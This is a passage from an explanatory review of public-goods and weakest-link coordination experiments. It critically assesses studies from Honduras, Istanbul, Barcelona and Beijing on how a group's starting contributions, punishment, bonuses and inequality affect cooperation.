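The contributions themselves are better evidence. After round three, a plot of them has two humps, one on each side of 6 lempiras. The split is visible without a method that was set to find two clusters, although the researchers judged it by eye. But the humps describe individual players, so a single group could contain people from both.

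One result in the study is evidence against a split. On average, players who gave less than 5.75 lempiras gave more in the next round, and those who gave more than 5.75 gave less. Papamichalis and colleagues call this level a tipping point, but contributions would move away from a tipping point, not towards it. The same pattern would appear if each person's contributions varied around their own fixed level, because an unusually high contribution tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

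### The 60 per cent mark

Villages where more people made high contributions at the start were more likely to end with high contributions. A village had an even chance of doing so when about 60 per cent of its players (margin of error 55 to 64 per cent) gave more than 5.75 lempiras in round one. Papamichalis and colleagues describe this as a critical mass above which cooperation tends to sustain itself. Their summary applies the idea to groups, although the estimate is for villages.

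Each village in this study, however, typically had about 19 players split into four separate groups, and players saw results only from their own group. A generous start in one group could not encourage the others, so any effect of a critical mass across the whole village could not have come through the game.

Individual habits are enough to produce a mark near 60 per cent. Suppose that 69 per cent of high starters and 18 per cent of low starters finish high, the averages in the first table, whatever their partners do. Half of a village's players will then finish high if about 62 per cent start high. The mark is above one half because high starters are more likely to fall than low starters are to rise.

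This calculation also produces a steep curve. In a village of 19, a majority would finish high about one time in seven if 8 players started high, half the time if 12 did, and four times in five if 15 did. The village results therefore don't show that a group needs a certain number of early cooperators, but they don't rule it out.

### How closely players followed their partners

The study's strongest causal claim is that players matched changes in their partners' previous contributions almost one for one. This is hard to establish because players influence each other in both directions, and a whole session can become more trusting at once. If Ana gives more after her partners gave more, she may have followed them, but they may have given more because she was generous earlier.

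Papamichalis and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by comparing each player with that player's own average, and with others in the same village and round. For the rest, they used an instrumental variable, which changes the partners' contributions but has no other way of affecting Ana's. They then checked whether Ana's contributions rise with the part of her partners' contributions that the instrument predicts. If the instrument affects Ana's contributions only through her partners, they must have caused any such rise.

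Different methods gave very different answers.

| How the response was estimated | Extra lempiras given when partners' previous average was 1 lempira higher |
|---|---|
| A model that allows for traits such as sex, schooling and number of friends | 0.00 |
| Comparing each player with their own average and with their village in that round | 0.75 |
| The same comparison, with partners' giving two rounds earlier as the instrument | 1.01 |
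| The same comparison, with an instrument based on who was in the group | Between −0.14 and 0.90 |

The figure of 1.01 has a very small margin of error, but it relies on a doubtful assumption that the instrument, partners' giving two rounds earlier, is connected to Ana's choice only through their giving in the previous round. The instrument predicts that giving extremely well, since people are fairly consistent, but this does not make the assumption true. Ana also saw the result of the earlier round and may still have been responding to it directly, and her partners' giving in that round may have been partly a response to what she had given before it.

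The last instrument is more convincing in this respect because the groups were formed at random. It combines the traits of a player's partners, such as their sex and religion, with round-by-round averages from other villages. It predicts contributions only weakly, so the resulting range is wide, including a response of zero but excluding a one-for-one response.

The exact size of players' response to their partners' contributions matters because small differences in it compound over ten rounds. Suppose two groups start 4 lempiras apart but are otherwise alike. If players respond one for one, the groups will still be 4 lempiras apart in round ten. With a response of 0.9 the gap shrinks to about 1.5 lempiras, and with 0.75 it shrinks to 0.3. Following partners can therefore keep groups apart for the whole game only if the response is very close to one, and can drive them further apart only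 if it is greater than one.

Papamichalis and colleagues also estimated how players responded to what their partners gave in the same round, and found an effect near zero. This is another reason to doubt the one-for-one figure. Players chose at the same time, so they couldn't respond directly to same-round contributions. But the estimate again used partners' traits as the instrument, and those traits stay the same throughout the game. If people with certain traits gave more in every round, their partners would have seen this in the previous round too, and a strong response to previous contributions should have appeared in the same-round estimate as well.

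Other results suggest that partners mattered. When the partners' previous average was 1 lempira higher, the odds that a high player would fall were about 39 per cent lower, and the odds that a low player would rise were about 57 per cent higher. But partners' contributions in the following round also predicted whether a player was currently high, even though later contributions cannot influence an earlier choice. The researchers therefore treat these results as associations. Partners probably had some influence, since many people reciprocate in other experiments, but the study does not show how much.

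### Sorting groups by how they began

In an appendix, Papamichalis and colleagues divided the groups into four equal classes by the share of members who started with high contributions, and followed each class's average contribution over the ten rounds. Groups with many high starters stayed high on average, and groups with few did not catch up. The researchers take this as a sign of strategic complementarity rather than full unravelling by backward induction.

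The check cannot distinguish between these explanations. Even if these players had known which round was last, backward induction would predict zero contributions from every group, not that low groups would increase their contributions to match high ones. Contributions of 6 or 7 lempiras already contradict the prediction of zero, whether or not the gap between groups persists.

Complementarity also does not always predict that groups with low contributions will stay low. In Fenig and colleagues' games with strong complementarity, players who followed their best responses would raise their contributions from any level above zero. Low contributions persist only if players need to expect a certain amount from the others before giving more is worthwhile, as in the earlier game with None and Middle.

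Stable personal differences would also produce the result in the appendix. The researchers sorted groups by how much their members gave in round one. If generous people stay generous, groups with more of them will keep contributing more, even if members ignore what the others give.

### Lasting paths or lasting people

Several of the study's results support this explanation. Differences between players accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in contributions, differences between villages for 3 per cent, and differences between groups for essentially none. Most of the rest was variation from round to round in what the same person gave. If members had strongly influenced one another, people in the same group should have become more alike, and differences between groups should have accounted for at least some of the variation.

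Papamichalis and colleagues could also predict a player's last contribution from what that player gave in rounds one to three, without any information about partners. Given one player whose final contribution was high and one whose was low, their model ranked the two correctly 83 per cent of the time. Early contributions could predict later ones because they influence what the group goes on to give, but also because they reflect the player's own disposition.

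Free riders do not appear to have pulled other group members into the low cluster. The researchers classed 220 players as free riders, all of whom were in that cluster. Groups with more free riders had more members in the low cluster, but each free rider adds one to that count. In a group of five without free riders, about 30 per cent of members were in the low cluster. Replacing one member with a free rider would raise the share by about 14 percentage points, even if the other four behaved exactly as before. The study's estimate implies a rise of 13 points, about what the replacement alone would produce.

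Papamichalis and colleagues explain the split with a model in which people enjoy giving, though each extra lempira adds less enjoyment, and dislike giving the same amount as their partners gave in the last round. If this dislike is strong enough, people move away from the common level and separate into high and low givers. But when the researchers fitted the model to the data, the estimated dislike was close to zero for about 96 per cent of players.

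Without that dislike, partners do not influence a player's choice in the model. Someone whose enjoyment of giving has strength *d* gives (0.5 × *d* ÷ 0.6)² lempiras, where 0.6 is the cost of giving one. The median estimate of *d* was 2.8, which corresponds to giving 5.4 lempiras. A quarter of players were at or below 1.9 (2.5 lempiras), and a quarter were at or above 3.4 (8.0 lempiras). These estimates describe people with different lasting tastes for giving, which does not fit well with the claim that they matched their partners one for one.

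According to the study's summary, well-connected people also steer groups onto the path of high contributions. Players with more friends in the village did give slightly more, about 0.03 lempiras per friend, but this doesn't show how they affected their anonymous partners.

A group's first rounds can affect its later contributions. To separate this effect from that of the group's members, an experimenter has to change how the group starts without choosing different kinds of people. *Beware of Broken Windows! First Impressions in Public-Good Experiment* describes laboratory experiments that tested whether first impressions themselves affect cooperation. They did, with and without punishment, in addition to the effect of participants' initial benevolence, so stable personal differences cannot fully explain the result.

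Expectations can also lead groups to start differently. In *Managing expectations* (2021), Engel, Kube and Kurschilgen told players either good or bad news about how cooperative other, unrelated groups had been. The news strongly affected both players' initial beliefs and how much they cooperated. In an earlier version of the study, *Can we manage first impressions in cooperation problems?* (2011), they reported that people within a group behaved more and more alike over time, whether the news was good or bad. This would be expected if groups were developing their own norms, and the variation between groups in Honduras lacks this kind of pattern.

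### Starting levels in Istanbul

Whether a high start lasts may depend on whether players can punish those who contribute little. Gürdal, Torul and Yahşi (2024), in *The seeds of success*, studied this with 120 students in Istanbul, who played Fehr and Gächter's ten-round game in fixed groups of four, with 20 tokens each per round. Half of the students played without punishment, while the other half could punish one another after seeing what each member had given. Each punishment point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3.

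| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution in round one | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Average contribution in round ten | 2.9 | 12.0 |
| Average contribution over all rounds | 6.1 | 10.9 |
| Average earnings per round | 23.6 | 19.4 |

Without punishment, most groups ended with similarly low contributions. In round ten, 11 of the 15 groups gave 3 tokens or less per person, three gave between 6.75 and 8.5, and one gave 12. High early contributions therefore did little to prevent low later ones in an ordinary linear game. Contributions continued to differ more between the Honduran groups, who played a game with the same return and no punishment. But those groups did not know when the game would end, and they differed from the students in age, income and much else. The comparison cannot show which of these differences mattered.

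With punishment, every group that began above 8.75 tokens finished at 12.25 or more, while groups that began low generally stayed low. Two groups that started 1 token apart finished 1.35 tokens apart on average. With only 15 groups, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below 1 to about 1.7, so the gaps clearly persisted but may not have widened.

The same pattern appears in an earlier experiment by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), who ran the game in 16 cities. Gürdal and colleagues reanalysed the data from six cities that resemble Istanbul in location, income and culture, including Athens, Minsk and Riyadh. In those cities, groups that started 1 token apart finished 0.98 tokens apart.

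To see whether the first round was enough to explain the later ones, Gürdal and colleagues built a simulation. They entered what the students had actually given in round one and let simple rules generate the rest. Players who had given less than the group average either stayed where they were or moved to a new contribution, calculated as

A player's predicted contribution in a round is 0.51 times their own previous contribution, plus 0.47 times the others' previous average, plus 0.40 times the punishment points they received, plus 0.15 times the round number.

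Suppose a player gives 6 tokens in round two while the others average 12, and receives two punishment points. If the player changes their contribution in round three, the rule predicts that they will give about 10 tokens. A similar rule applied to players who had given at least the average, except that punishment lowered their contributions.

Most simulated groups followed the real ones closely. Every simulated player used the same rules, so the players' personalities could affect the outcome only through what they gave in round one. The simulation therefore supports the importance of first-round contributions better than the Honduran data do. But the researchers estimated the rules from the same 15 groups, so the match shows only that first-round contributions and shared rules could be enough to explain the results, and does not rule out lasting differences between people.

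The clearest sign that early rounds affect later contributions comes from comparing two experiments at the same university. In the 2008 experiment, Istanbul students played ten rounds without punishment before they played with it. By the end of those ten rounds, contributions had fallen to almost nothing. When punishment became available, these students began at 6.5 tokens and averaged 7.1, while students in the other experiment, who had punishment from the start, began at 9.1 and averaged 10.9. Both sets of students came from the same pool, so lasting personal differences are unlikely to explain the gap. However, assignment to the two experiments was not random, and the sessions took place years apart.

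### What punishment changes

Punishment reduces the earnings of people who give less than the others. Students punished someone who had given less than them 52 per cent of the time, and assigned 1.09 points on average. When the other student had given at least as much as them, they punished only 18 per cent of the time, and assigned 0.33 points on average.

Suppose three players each give 12 tokens and the fourth gives 7. The fourth saves 3 tokens by holding back 5. At the average rates, the other three take away about 10 tokens in punishment, compared with about 3 if the fourth had matched them, so holding back would probably lose money. These rates average over small and large gaps in giving, so a gap of 5 tokens might draw somewhat more or less punishment.

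Gürdal and colleagues found that players were more likely to punish someone who had given little, especially if the rest of the group had given a lot. A player therefore has a stronger financial reason to contribute when the others contribute more, as with payoff complementarity. Here, though, the link exists only because people are willing to pay to punish, not because of the payoff rule.

Selfish players would not pay to punish in the last round, so backward induction still predicts zero contributions. But the students were no less likely to punish in the last round than the earlier trend would suggest, much as in Bayer's experiment with pairs.

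This helps explain why contributions stayed high through the last round, even though players knew it was coming. Players can still punish each other after seeing the round-ten contributions, so a player who expects to be punished for giving little has a reason to keep giving until the end.

Punishment does not reliably raise contributions in a group that starts low, though. If everyone gives 3 tokens, nobody stands out as a free rider, and members may even punish someone who gives more. Among students who had given at least the group average and then reduced their contributions, the reduction was about half a token larger for each punishment point they had received. Groups that could punish gave far more, but the cost of punishment left their members with 19.4 tokens per round, slightly less than the 20 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

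A bad start can also weaken punishment. In *Managing expectations*, punishment was much less effective in groups that had heard bad news about other groups before they began.

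## What keeps groups that start low from rising, and what lifts them

Few of the Honduran villagers who started with low contributions ended with high ones, and in Istanbul even punishment did not reliably raise contributions in groups that started low. Both experiments used the linear payoff rule. If payoff complementarity is strong enough, however, purely selfish players will raise their contributions from a low start on their own, unless another rule of the game prevents it.

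### When a low start corrects itself

In Fenig and colleagues' game, when all members give the same amount, each wants to give k times as much. Here k is the total slope of the best response, which is the number of tokens a player wants to add when every other member adds one. Suppose four players start at 2 tokens out of 20 and then always give the best response to the previous round.

| Round | k = 0.54 (ρ = 0.65) | k = 1 (ρ ≈ 0.60) | k = 1.33 (ρ = 0.58) | k = 2.26 (ρ = 0.54) |
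|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 2 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2 | 3.5 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 2 | 4.7 | 20 |
| 7 | below 0.1 | 2 | 11.1 | 20 |
| 10 | below 0.1 | 2 | 20 | 20 |

Contributions gradually fall when the slope is below 1, stay the same when it is 1, and rise when it is above 1. With a slope (k) of 1.33, the group needs about nine rounds to get from 2 tokens to 20. A known end does not hinder the rise, because each increase raises the player's own payoff in the same round.

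This rule holds only if a player whose partners give nothing also wants to give nothing. If a player's most profitable contribution is instead 4 tokens plus half of the others' average, a group that starts at zero rises to 8 tokens, even though the slope is only 0.5.

The climb can also easily stall near the bottom, because the first steps add little to a player's payoff. With k at 1.33 and everyone at 2 tokens, a player who moves up to the best response of 2.7 gains about 0.03 tokens. The same proportional step from 15 tokens gains about 0.2. Real players could stay near 2 tokens for a long time out of habit or caution and lose almost nothing by doing so.

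A single member who never gives can keep a group's contributions from rising. If one of the four always gives nothing, the other three respond to a much lower generalised mean. Their effective slope falls from 1.33 to about 0.66, so their contributions drift down to zero. With k at 2.26, the effective slope is still about 1.07, so their contributions keep rising, but slowly. Starting from 2 tokens, they reach only about 7 by round 20.

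### A minimum that turns a low start into a trap

Suppose the fund in the game with k at 1.33 pays nothing unless it produces at least as much as it would if all four members gave 6 tokens. If the others give 2 tokens each, a player cannot reach that minimum even by giving all 20. The player's best response is therefore to give nothing, and a group that would otherwise have risen to full contribution contributes nothing in the next round.

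The dividing line is about 3 tokens. If the others give slightly more than that, a selfish player gains by making up the whole shortfall, and the group soon reaches full contribution. Two groups that start at 2 and 4 tokens therefore end at opposite extremes, even though their members have the same motives and follow the same rule. Such payoffs would produce the persistent split that researchers looked for in Honduras.

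In Fenig's thesis experiment, players still coordinated on the better outcome with a minimum of this kind, although it widened the range of starting points from which best-responders would end at zero. A likely reason is that few groups started low enough to be affected. In the main experiment with strong complementarity, students expected their partners to give about 11 of 20 tokens in the first round. A minimum of 6 tokens each would not have hindered a group that started there.

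### When the lowest contribution sets the return

As ρ falls, the smallest contributions matter more to what the fund produces. If the formula averages the contributions instead of adding them, and ρ falls without limit, only the lowest contribution affects what the fund produces. Economists call this case the weakest-link game. An assembly line works this way if its slowest worker sets the speed for everyone.

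In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) had each player choose a whole number from 1 to 7. A player earned, in cents,

60 + 20 × (the lowest number in the group) − 10 × (own number).

Each player earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and 70 cents if everyone chooses 1. Someone who chooses 7 while another player chooses 1 earns 10 cents. A player does best by matching the lowest number chosen by the others, since each step above it loses 10 cents and each step below it saves 10 cents but gives up 20. Everyone choosing the same number is therefore an equilibrium for any of the seven numbers.

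After the first round, best-responders all move to the lowest number anyone chose in that round. They then stay there because the total slope is exactly 1. A large group is more likely than a small one to contain somebody who starts low. If each person has a 90 per cent chance of starting at 7, everyone starts at 7 in a pair 81 per cent of the time, but in a group of 15 only about 21 per cent of the time.

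Group size made a large difference in the laboratory. Van Huyck and colleagues ran seven sessions with 14 to 16 players, and the lowest choice in every session was 1 from the fourth round on. In contrast, 12 of 14 fixed pairs settled on 7. Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* combines these results with those of later experiments on similar games.

| Players in the group | Number of groups | Lowest choice in round five was 7 | Lowest choice in round five was 1 |
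|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Unravelling cannot explain these falls, although they look like the decay in linear games. Everyone choosing 7 is an equilibrium even in the last round, so backward induction does not rule it out in earlier ones. The large groups also reached the bottom with most of their ten rounds still to play. Each time their members chose 1, they did so because they correctly expected somebody else to choose 1.

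Large groups find it harder to rise because each member needs more confidence in the others. A player who moves up from 1 to 2 loses 10 cents if anyone stays behind and gains 10 if everybody moves, so the step pays only if the chance that all the others move is above one half. A player with one partner must therefore be more than 50 per cent sure that the partner will move, while a player with 14 partners who decide independently must be about 95 per cent sure of each one.

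### Why members keep giving little

Pessimistic beliefs alone can keep a group down, as in the large weakest-link groups, because each low result confirms them.

The risk of contributing alone can hold back even a fairly optimistic player. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that each of three partners will contribute has only about a 51 per cent chance that all three will. Whether that is enough depends on how much the player stands to lose if they don't, and perhaps on the player's attitude to risk.

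Conditional cooperators can keep giving little without being pessimistic or afraid. If every member matches what the others gave, the group stays at its starting level. Conditional cooperators also slow a group that would otherwise rise. Suppose two of four members best-respond with k at 1.33, and the other two each give 80 per cent of the average that the other members gave in the previous round. Starting from 2 tokens, the group rises to less than 5 tokens by round 20, whereas four best-responders would have reached 20 tokens by round 10.

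Members who care only about money lower contributions under payoff rules with k below 1, but they are the ones who start raising them when k is above 1. In that case, the group is held back by members who give nothing even when giving would earn them more, perhaps because they want to earn more than their partners.

As in Honduras, a low start may also persist simply because the same people are still playing. The economist Al-Ubaydli gives the example of players who dislike risk in the stag hunt, a game in which each player can take a safe payoff or try for a higher one that depends on others joining in. These players may choose the safe option in every round, whatever happened in the first. In a weakest-link game that has settled at the lowest contribution, pessimists, cautious players, matchers and most selfish players all behave the same way. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to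 change something and see whether the same people start to give more.

### Raising the reward for coordinating

Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, let groups fail and then tried to rescue them. Students in Barcelona and Cleveland played as the four employees of a firm, staying in the same group for 30 rounds. In each round, an employee chose to work hard for 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours and earned

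200 − 5 × own hours + bonus × (the lowest hours in the group)

in experimental pesetas, with 500 pesetas worth one dollar or one euro. After each round, the employees saw all four choices, without names. The bonus was 6 for the first ten rounds. For the second ten, it rose to 8, 10 or 14 in most groups and stayed at 6 in the others as a control. Employees learned the bonus at the start of each block of ten rounds and did not know what would follow.

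At all four bonus levels, any number of hours is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. Raising the bonus therefore does not remove the low equilibrium, but it makes leaving it less risky and more rewarding.

| Bonus | Earnings if all choose 40 hours | Confidence needed in each partner to go from 0 to 10 hours | Rounds at 40 hours that repay one round of choosing 40 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 240 | 94% | 5 |
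| 8 | 320 | 85% | 2 |
| 10 | 400 | 79% | 1 |
| 14 | 560 | 71% | 1 |

Everyone earns 200 if nobody works hard. An employee who alone chooses 40 hours earns nothing that round. If the others then follow, even the smallest rise in the bonus lets the employee recover the loss within two rounds.

Brandts and Cooper designed the first ten rounds so that groups would do badly, and most did. By round ten, at least one employee was choosing 0 hours in 45 of the 58 groups, and all four were in 26 groups. Thirty-eight of those 45 groups then received a higher bonus. By round 20, all four employees were choosing 40 hours in 15 of the 38 groups, while at least one employee was still choosing 0 in 11.

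A fresh start alone had no lasting effect. When the control groups began their second block with the same bonus, average hours jumped from 9 to 16, but the lowest choices did not rise, and the average was back at its old level by round 15. In the groups with a higher bonus, the average jumped from 8 to 24 hours.

A larger rise in the bonus did not work visibly better than a smaller one, and may have worked worse. Among groups that had been at the bottom, 7 of 24 reached full effort with a bonus of 14, compared with 8 of 14 with a bonus of 8 or 10. Brandts and Cooper consider the weak result at 14 too consistent to be an accident, but their only suggestion is that people who already earn well may not bother to look for more. With so few groups, it is safer to conclude only that the larger rise did not work better. The same conclusion appears in the published version, Brandts and Cooper (2006).

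Brandts and Cooper argue that employees already knew they would all be better off at 40 hours but lacked a shared moment at which to move. An announcement that everyone heard gave them one. If the main obstacle had been the risk of working alone, the highest bonus should have helped most, because it required the least confidence. Lasting selfishness or timidity is also unlikely to have kept most of these groups down, because nearly all the same employees raised their hours immediately.

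Groups in which more employees added at least 20 hours in the first round after the rise tended to end higher, though this relationship narrowly missed statistical significance. A small step by everyone did not predict success. In successful groups, the cautious employees caught up with the bold ones over the following rounds, while in failed groups the bold ones gave up. Brandts and Cooper fitted several learning models to the data, but none reproduced this pattern. Simulated employees who were slow to respond stayed low and pulled their groups back down, whereas many of the real ones raised their hours once others had led.

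Employees could follow a leader only because they saw everyone's hours. In related experiments, Brandts and Cooper showed players only the lowest choice. Groups failed about as often at first, but far fewer of them recovered when the bonus was raised.

The improvement could outlast the higher bonus. In 19 groups, the bonus fell from 14 to 10 or back to 6 after round 20, and in ten of them the lowest choice was the same in round 29 as in round 20. When the bonus fell to 10, the average of the lowest choices rose. When it fell to 6, that average dropped sharply but stayed above its level in the first ten rounds. Eight of the groups that went back to 6 had been above the bottom. Two of these stayed at 40 hours throughout, and in each of the other six somebody cut their hours at once. Two of the six recovered because the remaining employees held steady. In the other four, at least one of the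 remaining employees also cut their hours in the next round.

Groups with a longer history of failure were somewhat harder to rescue. When the control groups received a bonus of 14 after 20 rounds, their employees at first responded as strongly as those who had waited only ten. But the employees who had moved up lost patience sooner when their partners were slow to follow.

### Starting with small stakes or few people

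A group can also avoid getting stuck at low contributions by starting with small stakes. Experimenters tested this with a weakest-link game in which each player could contribute a fixed stake or nothing, and contributing paid off only if every member contributed. In the first six rounds, the stake was high for some groups, low for others, and for the rest started low and rose slightly each round. All groups then faced the same high stake in rounds seven to twelve.

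| Stake in rounds one to six | Groups in which everyone contributed in round twelve |
|---|---|
| High | 16.7% |
| Low, then a jump to high | 33.3% |
| Rising gradually | 61.1% |

Groups that cooperated at low stakes lost much of that cooperation when the stakes jumped suddenly. When stakes rose gradually, players had already seen their partners contribute at nearly the same stake, so each step required only a little more trust. In a smaller follow-up, the experimenters asked players how likely the others were to contribute. Their estimates rose and fell with each round's results, and they contributed accordingly.

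The experimenters assigned players to the three patterns at random, so lasting differences in character cannot explain the gap. When the experimenters shuffled everyone into new groups of strangers at the high stake, players from the gradual pattern were initially 12.2 percentage points more likely to contribute than the rest. This advantage shrank once they met partners who did not contribute, as we would expect if they had been more optimistic about their partners rather than had a stronger preference for cooperating.

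Weber applied the same idea to the size of the group. Sessions began with two people playing the 1-to-7 game and grew, mostly one person at a time, until 12 were playing. In nine sessions, the newcomers had seen the lowest choice of every earlier round. Three of these groups were still choosing 7 when they reached 12 members and kept doing so for at least two rounds. Another held at 5, and another at 3. In five sessions that started with 12 people, the lowest choice always fell to 1. In all three growing groups whose newcomers knew nothing of the earlier rounds, it also fell to 1 by the time the group had eight members.

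A large group can play 7 if everyone knows that it always has. But growing a group often failed even when newcomers knew its history, and it doesn't help a large group that is already at the bottom. Four of the groups that had stayed above 1 also fell in one of the last two rounds, although choosing 7 remained an equilibrium to the end. A few players seem to stop cooperating because the game is ending, even when stopping loses them money.

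Letting people choose whom to play with may be a more dependable remedy. In *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, players who could choose their partners reached the best equilibrium in both medium-sized and large groups, and total earnings were 40 to 60 per cent higher than when players could not choose.

### Friends and strangers

People may be more willing to take the first risk with someone they know. Chierchia, Tufano and Coricelli (2017), in *Friends or Strangers?*, asked 78 people in Los Angeles to bring a friend, and had each of them play a stag hunt with the friend and with an anonymous stranger. A player could take a safe payoff or try for $15, but trying paid nothing unless the other person tried too. The safe payoff took 20 values between $0 and $15. When it was $7.50, trying paid more on average only if the other person was more than 50 per cent likely to try, and at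 $10 the threshold was 67 per cent.

Players took the risk more often with friends than with strangers. When the safe payoff was in the middle of the range, Chierchia and colleagues estimate that the odds of trying for the $15 were roughly three to four times as high with a friend as with a stranger. Players learned no results until the session ended, so the difference cannot come from anything that happened during the games.

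The same people also played an entry game, in which a player who took the risk received the $15 only if the other person played safe. Here the choices are substitutes, and players took the risk less often with friends. Chierchia and colleagues suggest that people expect friends to think as they do, which helps when both must make the same choice but hinders them when they must make different ones. Consistent with this, players who saw their friends as more similar to themselves were more cautious in the entry game.

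But kindness would produce much the same pattern. Trying for the $15 in the stag hunt gives a friend the chance to earn it too, and holding back in the entry game leaves the prize to the friend. Either motive would help friends start high when contributions are complements. Since nobody received feedback, the experiment cannot show whether friends would also recover better from a low start.

### Showing players what others earn

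Information about the others can hurt as well as help. In Fenig's thesis experiments, emphasising income differences could make cooperation collapse.

At ρ = 0.58, each player earns 87.3 tokens if all four give 20. If one player gives 15, that player earns 86.6 and the others earn 81.6 each. Giving less lowers the player's income by 0.7 tokens but makes it the highest in the group. A competitive player may find that attractive. Partners who see that the smallest contributor earned the most may conclude that giving less earns more, and if they copy it, everyone's income falls.

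This differs from the feedback that helped Brandts and Cooper's employees, who saw how much the others had worked but not how much they had earned. In both games, showing incomes instead of contributions shifts attention from an example worth following to whoever gained most from the others' effort.

### Unequal members and a shared target

When the fund pays only above a threshold, members have to agree on who gives how much. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) shows that unequal resources make this harder. In its threshold game, 554 students in Beijing played in fixed pairs for 20 rounds, a number announced in advance. In the equal version, each partner had 24 tokens per round and received a reward of 20 if the pair gave at least 24 in total.

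Nobody would give the whole 24 tokens alone for a reward of 20, so both giving nothing is an equilibrium. A selfish player gains by making up the shortfall only if the partner gives more than 4 tokens. If both give 12, each ends with 32 tokens instead of 24, and neither can gain by giving a different amount.

Suppose one partner has 36 tokens and the other 12, with the target still at 24. They could give 12 each, which leaves the richer partner with 44 tokens and the poorer one with 20. Or each could give half of what they have, 18 and 6, which leaves them with 38 and 26. Both arrangements are equilibria and both sound fair. If each partner follows the arrangement that leaves them better off, they give 12 and 6, miss the target and lose what they gave. If each gives the larger of their two possible amounts, they give 18 and 12 and waste 6 tokens.

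In all three versions with unequal endowments, pairs reached the target less often and earned less in total than equal pairs. The gap was largest in the early rounds, when many unequal pairs missed or overshot the target. Pairs with unequal productivity but equal endowments did about as well as fully equal pairs. In that version, one partner's tokens counted three times as much towards a target of 48. That partner could reach the target alone by giving 16 tokens and still gain 4, so the low equilibrium no longer existed.

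Reciprocity could not raise contributions in a struggling pair as it can in linear games. Up to the target, one partner's tokens make the other's worth giving, but the more one partner gives toward the target, the less the other needs to give. Wang and colleagues found that players responded only weakly to a partner's earlier contribution, or gave less after the partner had given more.

In a linear game, by contrast, inequality could help. Total earnings were highest when the partner with more tokens was also the more productive one, because both partners could aim to give everything they had. With a threshold, the same arrangement lowered total earnings. Groups of four with unequal endowments kept missing the target at a high rate through all 20 rounds.
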